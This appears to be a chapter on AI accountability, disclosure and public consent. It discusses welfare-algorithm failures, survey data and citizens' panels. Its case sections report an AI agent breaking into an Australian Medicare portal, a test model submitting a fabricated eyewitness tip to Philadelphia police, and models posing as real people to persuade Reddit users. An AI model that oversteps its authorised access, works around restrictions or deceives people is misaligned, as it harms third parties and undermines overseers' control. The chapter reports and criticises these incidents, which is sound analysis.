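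More transparency might have helped only in part. Publishing the model's inputs would probably have ended the use of nationality, which is hard to defend in public. But the all-or-nothing rule was already public, because the Council of State had been publishing judgments based on it for years, and few people outside the affected families paid attention.

About 70,000 parents later asked the government to recognise them as victims, and it has accepted more than half. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000. In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using nationality data in an unlawful and discriminatory way.

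### The breach of a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into a Services Australia portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Services Australia is the department that ran Robodebt under an earlier name. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

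OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information. The agency and the people who depend on it were still affected persons, although they had not asked the agent to do anything. OpenAI describes the activity as internal training and evaluation, which sounds more like building a system than deploying it. But an agent with access to live websites can affect whoever is behind them, and from Canberra the difference would have been hard to see. (The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic have run into the same ambiguity.)

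The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company told no one in Australia for another 29 days. It then emailed Services Australia's address for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and several security bodies heard about the breach nine days after the email, about three months after it happened.

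The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate". It also finds that the government's procedures, designed for malicious attacks, were not suited to recognising a new kind of incident. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), admitting that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled the response better. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company later told an Australian inquiry its initial responses "fell short".

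Faster notice would have let Services Australia repair the portal up to twelve weeks sooner, leaving less time for somebody malicious to find the same weakness. Only OpenAI could have prevented the breach itself, and human attention alone would not have been enough. One person spending a second on each of a billion runs, day and night, would need nearly 32 years. A developer can instead keep test agents away from real websites, or have software halt a run and alert a person when an agent tries to get past a restriction.

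Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications "minor". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), his government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans a regulator that can penalise AI companies for breaking mandatory safety rules, refusing independent checks or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. The review also suggested making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model's harmful conduct. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

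The planned penalties would provide the consequences that Bovens's definition of accountability requires. Until they exist, Australia depends on companies to voluntarily disclose what they find in their own records. PM&C also wants the government to encourage leading AI companies to set up research and training in Australia, to increase its influence over them. This could easily give the companies influence over the government instead, since it may hesitate to fine a company whose investment it has courted.

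### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Four weeks after the Medicare breach, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it landed on a page that the Philadelphia police run to collect information from the public about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form as a witness, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description of the killer.

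Anthropic had told the model not to sign in or register anywhere, give out personal details, buy anything or send anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A false murder tip is arguably destructive, but the model did not treat it that way, and nobody had to approve the form before the model submitted it.

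The tip never reached a detective. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in their records marked as spam, and that they had known nothing about it until Anthropic contacted them. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company had discovered the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives 7 October as the date it notified the police. The police therefore waited 81 days to be told, almost exactly as long as Services Australia. Anthropic had known about the tip for only nine of those days, while OpenAI had known about its breach for at least 29.

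In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic says that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems accurate, but in this case it was because of the spam filter. Without it, detectives might have spent days on an invented sighting, the victim's family might have had false hope, and an innocent person who fit a description might have had to explain where they were. None of these people were Anthropic's customers or had volunteered for a test. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and reminded technology companies that "unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators".

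Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. This explains the false tip rather poorly, because the form was open to anyone and the model had no obstacle to get around. A gap in the instructions, combined with a test on live websites, seems enough to explain it.

If a person had reviewed each form before it went to a real site, they would very likely have stopped this one, because an eyewitness account by a language model is an obvious error. But the experiments on oversight suggest that a reviewer's attention would drift over thousands of harmless newsletter sign-ups. Using saved copies of web pages would be safer. Anthropic could also have built its own practice sites or recruited willing website owners, so getting consent was practical here, unlike in a fraud check.

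Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, notes that the report also covers internal use of Claude outside evaluations. Anthropic is also changing its training. It briefed the White House, notified the agencies involved and met police officials, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

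Anthropic's report does not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The second reason is sensible while a weakness remains unfixed, but secrecy leaves each agency to decide whether people should know. The public knows about Philadelphia, for example, because the police came forward.

### An experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to know how persuasive AI is when people don't realise they are arguing with it. From November 2024 to March 2025 they posted more than 1,000 comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Language models wrote the comments, sometimes posing as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed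 the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the reply could appeal to that person.

The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* reported that the AI comments were three to six times as likely as human ones to change the poster's mind. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had finished, and the moderators told the forum's users on 26 April 2025.

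This case had human oversight. The researchers said they read every comment before posting it, so a person approved each one written as a fictional survivor. Reviewers who share a system's goals can stop it from insulting people or giving dangerous advice, but they are unlikely to object to its design. The researchers reportedly told the model in its prompts that the forum's users had given informed consent and that it did not need to worry about ethics.

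An ethics committee reviewed the project beforehand and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The researchers later decided to personalise the arguments and didn't go back to the committee about the change.

The researchers argued that the experiment needed people who didn't know about it, and that its findings would help society guard against manipulation. The first point has some force, because people argue differently when they are looking for a machine. But the researchers could have asked members to join a study in which some unnamed accounts would be AI, and told them everything afterwards. That would have made the setting a little less natural. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion with posts downloaded from the same forum, without publishing AI replies there.

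Valid consent would have removed most of the grounds for complaint, rather than only revealing the harm sooner, because the main wrong was that people became research subjects and confided in invented strangers without agreeing to either. Someone who thinks good results are enough would find it harder to say what went wrong, unless the deception upset people or made them trust the forum less.

The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and its ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers agreed not to publish the results. The people who had replied to the accounts received an apology but could not take back what they had said.

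### The strike on a school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. The American military used Palantir's Maven, an AI-enabled system that helps analysts identify and prioritise targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran.

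The role of AI in that strike is in dispute. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. According to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

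These statements could all be true. Software can work as its maker intended and still pass on an old record that lists a school as a military building. An officer can then make the final decision by looking at the same record. In that case a human was in the loop, but only a check against newer or independent information, such as a recent photograph, could have saved the children.

The pace of the attack does not show how carefully people checked the targets. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but each of 50 teams working around the clock would have had 72 minutes per target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. The Pentagon could clear this up by publishing how long people spent on the Minab target, what they saw and who could have stopped the strike. If the reports of ignored warnings are correct, someone knew enough but could not change the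 outcome, as with Palmen's memo.

Consent cannot be a condition for using AI to choose military targets, because nobody consents to being a target. Telling the public in advance that the military uses Maven would not have protected the school. The law of war protects civilians by requiring the attacker to take feasible steps to verify that a target is military and to avoid harming civilians. These duties predate AI and apply whether a person or a program suggested the target.

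Disclosure matters more afterwards, when families and legislators want to know who should answer for the deaths. So far the inquiry has produced no public account for them to question. The military, Palantir and Anthropic each had some part in the system or its supply. A supplier that doesn't know how a customer used its model can tell an inquiry little, and it can't correct faults it never hears about.

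### Six failures and no denominator

These six cases give no failure rate. Suppose someone picks six failures at random and finds that all of them lacked independent review. If 90% of comparable deployments lack it, the chance of this result would be 0.9^6, or about 53%, even if review made no difference. If only 20% lack it, the chance would be 0.2^6, or 1 in 15,625, and the result would be strong evidence that review matters. Nobody has counted how many comparable deployments lack review, so we don't know which situation is closer to the truth. The six cases above are also not a random sample, because they were chosen partly for having a missing condition.

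Deployments that go well without these conditions rarely lead to an inquiry. Philadelphia's spam filter may be one of them. Presumably no person read the tip before the filter set it aside, nobody explained the decision to the sender, and the people who write to the police never voted on the filter's settings. The filter was still the only safeguard that worked. It may also have set aside genuine tips, but if so, nobody has reported it.

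The sample is also skewed toward cases that became public. The Medicare and Philadelphia cases became known because the developers searched their own records and disclosed what they found, so a company that never searched would look safer than either. The table's last column depends on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. Those guesses are strongest for the Reddit experiment and weakest for Minab, where the basic facts are still disputed.

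| Case | Human oversight | Transparency | Decentralised control | Consent or authorisation | Would the missing condition have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Staff seldom checked actual payslips | Weak: legal warnings and a key ruling stayed private | One department set the terms until a court case ended the scheme | No statute allowed debts based on averaging alone | Payslip checks, probably yes. Publishing the 2017 ruling might have ended it sooner. |
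| Dutch childcare benefits | Officials reviewed files without knowing why the model had flagged them | The model's inputs were secret, but the all-or-nothing rule was public | Several bodies could intervene, and for years none did | A statute existed, which officials and courts interpreted harshly | Only in part. Disclosure might have ended the use of nationality, but not the harsh repayments. |
| Medicare portal | Nobody stopped the agent in time | OpenAI told the agency after 83 days | OpenAI alone controlled the agent | None | Limits on the agent, yes. Notice would only have revealed the breach sooner. |
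| Philadelphia tip | Nobody had to approve the form | Anthropic told the police after 81 days | Anthropic alone controlled the test | None | Approval before submission, very likely yes. Notice would only have revealed the tip sooner. |
| Reddit experiment | Researchers read every comment | None until the experiment was over | The researchers set the terms, and the ethics committee could only advise | None | Consent, yes |
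| Minab strike | A person reportedly made the final decision, but how well is unclear | The Pentagon had published no findings by late November | The US military, with private suppliers | Not applicable to civilians under attack | A check against newer information, possibly. Disclosure would mainly help afterwards. |

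## Surveys and citizens' panels on who should decide

When an AI system affects a whole country, nobody can ask everyone for permission. Organisers of surveys and citizens' panels instead ask a sample of people and treat their answer as everyone's. Whether this can replace individual consent depends largely on what the organisers asked and whether anybody had to act on the answer.

### How much say people want

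About six in ten US adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 people in June 2025. Another 17% were comfortable with the control they had, and 21% were unsure (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*).

A year later, Pew asked 3,488 adults about AI in healthcare (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). 63% wanted more say over whether AI plays a part in their care, and 53% thought they had little or none. About eight in ten wanted to know if AI helps make a diagnosis, and 56% wanted to know even if it only schedules the appointment. But 46% did not know whether a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care. Only 16% said that one had, and 22% of those felt they understood very or extremely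 well how it was used. So only about 3.5% of adults (0.16 × 0.22) know AI has been used in their care and feel they understand well how it was used.

Americans also tend to think that AI is moving too fast. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 63% of 5,119 adults said in February that AI is advancing too quickly, 19% that it is advancing at about the right pace, and 2% that it is advancing too slowly. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% of 1,320 US adults said in June and July that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% that it had done too much.

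There is much less agreement on who should decide. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans on this and other questions. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports British results from the innovation charity Nesta.

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | How much confidence do you have in the US government to regulate AI effectively? | 67% not too much or none |
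| The same survey | How much confidence do you have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly? | 59% not too much or none |
| Anthropic: 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, November–December 2025 | Whom do you trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used? (paraphrased) | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, international bodies 20%, state and local government 19%, AI companies 15% |
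| Annenberg Public Policy Center: 1,330 US adults, February–March 2026 | Should the federal government or state governments take the lead on regulating AI? | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |
| Horton: over 2,000 UK adults, published December 2025 | Do you trust the public sector to use AI responsibly? (paraphrased) | 40% yes |

In Anthropic's survey, 71% still wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. Someone can consistently want rules because they distrust companies, yet doubt that the present government will write good ones. Britons seem to want a regulator independent of both companies and government. *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025) reports polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 89% supported an independent regulator for AI.

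Independent experts score highest in the table, but they fall short of a majority, and the question doesn't specify who would appoint them. People probably also find it easier to trust an unnamed expert than a government they have watched for years. The American figures may not apply elsewhere. According to The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap*, the US has the lowest trust in its own government to regulate AI of any country surveyed.

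### "Strong public buy-in"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until two conditions are met: most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the plan has "strong public buy-in". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the statement has more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

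Under the second condition, even a developer with a provably safe superintelligence would have to wait for the public to agree. That is close to a demand for democratic authorisation, but the Statement does not specify which public has to agree, how large a majority is needed or who would do the counting.

Alongside the Statement, the institute released a poll of 2,000 US adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Participants first read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. It also reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, while only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible". Asked who should determine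 the course of advanced AI, respondents put international scientific organisations first and national government agencies a close second.

Fortune (2025) quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the poll's finding. If 5% chose the fastest option, the other 95% presumably include people who were unsure and people who would accept advanced AI if it were developed more slowly.

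The 64% combines two groups. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said superintelligence should never be developed, and 34% said it should be developed only once someone has confirmed that it is safe and controllable. The article discloses that the institute funds Transformer's publisher. If scientists reached a consensus on safety and everyone outside the "never" group then agreed to go ahead, support would be 70%, which would be a landslide in an election, but about 80 million American adults would still be opposed. "Buy-in" can therefore only mean a collective decision that binds people who voted against it, and making such a decision requires a procedure.

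### Why a favourable poll is not consent

Small changes in a question can affect survey results more than sampling error does. In the institute's poll, 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. When Anthropic surveyed people a few weeks later on what would best ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest, only 27% put slowing development for safety in their top three, while 47% chose legal liability for AI companies. The sampling error in Anthropic's survey is about 0.6 percentage points, so chance can't explain the 37-point gap between the two surveys. The results probably differ because people judged a pause by itself in the first survey but had to rank slowing development against other measures in the second. Both results can be accurate, so campaigners can cite whichever supports their position.

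*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of Americans in one survey thought AI development was too fast, while 72% in another preferred to slow it down.

Opinions are also still changing. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and found that opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.55. If everyone had shifted against data centres by the same amount, it would have been 1, so many people must have moved by different amounts or in opposite directions, or answered a little carelessly. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026. People can change their minds about anything, but elections are held on set dates and then held again, while a company that relied on polls could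 choose which month's results to use.

What people think they are agreeing to also matters. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the expectations of US adults with those of staff at Anthropic, where the study was done. Among the adults, 39% expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff. Over half the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI could by then handle at least four fifths of their current work. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, surveyed in August, and notes that the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today.

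Nobody knows which group is right about 2030. If Anthropic's staff are right, Americans who approve of AI development now are approving something much bigger than they have in mind. The staff may also be too optimistic about their own product. Either way, the people asking for permission would be picturing something different from what the public has in mind when giving it, and a pollster who asks about "advanced AI" can't tell which one a respondent means.

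The fraud model is an example of how little a favourable survey answer can authorise. In Pew's 2025 survey, which the agency might be tempted to quote, 70% of Americans said AI should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in government benefit claims. The question did not mention stopping payments, a private company or 30 honest people a day. Pew also put it to all adults. If 5% of them claim benefits, the result could be 70% even with every claimant opposed, as long as about 74% of the others were in favour.

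Respondents to the survey also had no power to refuse the use of AI. Even if 70% had said that AI should play no role, no agency would have had to stop using it.

Polls can undermine a claim to consent more easily than they can establish one. A company that says the public has tacitly accepted its authority has to explain why only 15% of respondents trust companies like it to make the decisions. That figure is more believable because it comes from a developer's own survey and reflects badly on developers. It removes one of the easier arguments that companies have the right to decide, though it doesn't prove that they lack it.

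Researchers have also begun to simulate respondents. In *Conditional Endorsement*, Das, Leduc and Guha (2026) used data from a real skills survey to have a language model simulate 3,200 Canadian adults and rate policies in Canada's national AI strategy. Almost all the ratings of support were favourable. Das and colleagues do not present these ratings as estimates of public opinion, and a simulated respondent cannot consent for the person it resembles.

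### Letting the public draft the rules

Deliberative exercises try to address participants' lack of knowledge. In a *deliberative poll*, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefings, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller, meets for longer and writes recommendations.

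An early experiment let the public write rules for an AI model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that tests ways for the public to steer technology, recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each.

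The software, Polis, sorted them into two groups with different patterns of opinion. To find rules that both groups could accept, the organisers used a score that, in simplified form, multiplies the share who agree in one group by the share who agree in the other. Suppose the groups have 700 and 300 members. A statement with 90% support in the larger group and 40% in the smaller has 75% support overall, but scores only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A statement with 70% support in both groups has less support overall but scores higher, at 0.49. The method therefore protects a sizeable minority from being outvoted, at least if the software finds it.

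Anthropic turned the most widely accepted statements into a list of principles, about half of which overlapped with its own, and trained a small test model on them. The test model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's list and showed less social bias. It was never a product, and Anthropic had not promised to adopt anything. But when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this exercise, on respect for disability rights.

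Outsiders can trace this change, but it is small. Anthropic picked the principle, and the participants had no say over the many others. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole list, without needing anyone's permission, with a much longer document written mainly by its own staff.

Other exercises have had larger ambitions but no more authority.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they concluded | Was anyone bound? |
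|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Community Forum, a deliberative poll run with Stanford, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Chatbots may draw on past conversations if users know about it | No, Meta could ignore the results |
| People's Panel on AI, UK, 2023 | 11 members of the public, who followed events around the government's AI summit | Seven recommendations, including a global body for AI that involves citizens | No. The UN has since set up a scientific panel, but its members are experts and it only advises |
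| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 randomly selected people, over three weekends | Nine messages on how the EU should handle AI | No |
| The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, since 2024 | About 1,000 people per round, recruited online in dozens of countries | Opinions on a changing set of questions, such as trust in chatbots | No |
| OpenAI's survey on its rules for model behaviour, 2025 | Over 1,000 people in several countries | Mostly agreed with OpenAI's existing rules | No. OpenAI adopted some suggested changes and rejected or postponed others |

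The closest example of a citizens' panel whose advice became law is from Taiwan, where scammers were using deepfakes of celebrities in online advertisements. In March 2024 the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population. They met online in groups of about ten and strongly supported making platforms verify who pays for an advertisement and share liability for victims' losses. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law containing both measures.

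The government already wanted tougher rules, so the law might have passed without the panel. Still, the contrast with the company exercises is suggestive. The Taiwanese recommendations were specific, the organiser could put them before a legislature, and the burden fell on the platforms rather than the organiser. When a developer asks the public about its own model, the developer would bear the burden of any demanding recommendation and can reject it.

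Random selection has limits too. People who answer a text message from a ministry are probably more interested in politics, or more trusting, than people who delete it. A small panel can also miss a minority altogether. If 2% of the population have had a benefit payment wrongly stopped, the chance that a random panel of 60 includes none of them is

0.98^60 ≈ 30%.

Organisers of a panel on fraud models would do better to reserve seats for claimants, even though the panel would then no longer be representative of the public.

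### Participation washing

Critics call it *participation washing* when an organisation claims to include people without giving them any power. Sherry Arnstein made the same complaint about city planning in the United States in 1969. She described a ladder with eight rungs: manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. She regarded the bottom two as non-participation, the middle three as tokenism, and only the top three as a share of power.

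*To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay published by OECD.AI, applies the ladder to AI. It cites a review of 80 participatory projects, the vast majority of which consulted particular communities on narrow details. According to the essay, most projects involve people during design but return control to the builders at launch, even though the system keeps changing. If the welfare agency asked 40 claimants to approve the fraud model in January and the company updated it every month, by December the agency would be running a model that none of the 40 had seen, and could still say that it had consulted the community.

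The usual reply, which Himmelreich makes, is that real participation takes time and money. The OECD.AI essay concedes this, drawing on its author's experience in Malawi. The author's team is working there on a voice-based crisis reporting system, and community councils are to oversee its data practices, updates and deployment. Travel, translation and compensation cost more than a typical AI development budget. Emergencies also call for faster decisions than a council can make. The essay calls these projects early experiments, so they don't yet show that the top of the ladder is workable.

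A stronger reply is to question whether participants should have as much power as possible, as Arnstein's ladder implies, since the rest of the public did not choose them. If 60 people picked by lot could overrule the Belgian parliament, millions of voters would lose influence to a group they could not vote out. For public policy, it is often right for a panel to advise and an elected legislature to decide. Consultation is not a sham in that case, provided the organiser calls it consultation.

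This defence works for Taiwan and Belgium but much less well for Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, because the company that receives the advice has no elected body behind it. The company decides alone both before and after the exercise. Its consultation may improve the product, as the disability principle perhaps did, but it adds almost nothing to the company's right to set the rules.

A panel can have more than an advisory role without having control. In Belgium's German-speaking community, a permanent citizens' council has chosen subjects for citizens' assemblies since 2019, and politicians have to discuss the assemblies' recommendations in public and justify rejecting any of them. A developer could accept a similar duty in advance, with a deadline. The agency could give its 40 claimants a veto over any update that raises the number of wrongful stops, which would also address the timing problem.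 Neither arrangement would be expensive compared with building the model.

### A referendum, and who would vote in it

A referendum would give everyone a vote and could bind a government. Steven Boykey Sidley calls for one in an early 2026 *Crossed Wires* column for Daily Maverick, arguing that the public is entitled to a say in how a system that shapes billions of lives is governed. He quotes the campaigner Tristan Harris, who says "basically six people" are determining the future of eight billion. Sidley admits he has "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper".

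That is a serious difficulty, though countries have voted on technology before. In 1978 Austria held a referendum on whether to open a finished nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf. Voters said no by about one percentage point, and the plant never opened. The question worked because it concerned one plant, which the state had the power to keep closed. "Do you approve of AI?" would not work, because it concerns no specific project and a state could not simply carry out the answer. A better question might be whether a company must obtain the legislature's approval before it trains a model above a certain size. Even that would quickly become outdated as developers learn to get the same abilities out of smaller models.

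AI also crosses borders. Suppose a company wants to deploy a system in three countries with 300 million, 60 million and 10 million voters. Support is 60% in the largest and 20% in each of the others. If all the votes go into one pool, the yes side has

180 + 12 + 2 = 194 million

out of 370 million, or 52%. The system goes ahead in two countries that rejected it by four to one. Switzerland guards against this in constitutional votes by requiring a majority of cantons as well as of voters. Under such a rule the proposal would fail, but if every country counted equally, the two smaller ones could block something that 180 million people in the largest had voted for.

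When a company can withhold a product from one country, as it could with a chatbot or a fraud model, the obvious solution is for each country to vote separately. One electorate can then refuse the product without depriving the others of it. Separate votes don't help when the effects cross borders anyway. Austrians had rejected nuclear power at home, but they could not vote on the Czech plant at Temelín, about 50 kilometres from their border. More than 900,000 of them signed a petition against the plant in 2002, and it is still running.

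Superintelligence would raise the same problem as Temelín, the Czech nuclear plant near the Austrian border, but on a global scale, because people everywhere would be exposed to the risks of a decision made in another country. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal raised this problem on a small scale, since no vote in Australia could have changed how OpenAI tested its models in the United States. A national referendum is therefore more useful for refusing than for agreeing. If American voters stopped an American company, they would also spare people abroad who feared its system, but they could not consent on those people's behalf by voting to let the company go ahead.
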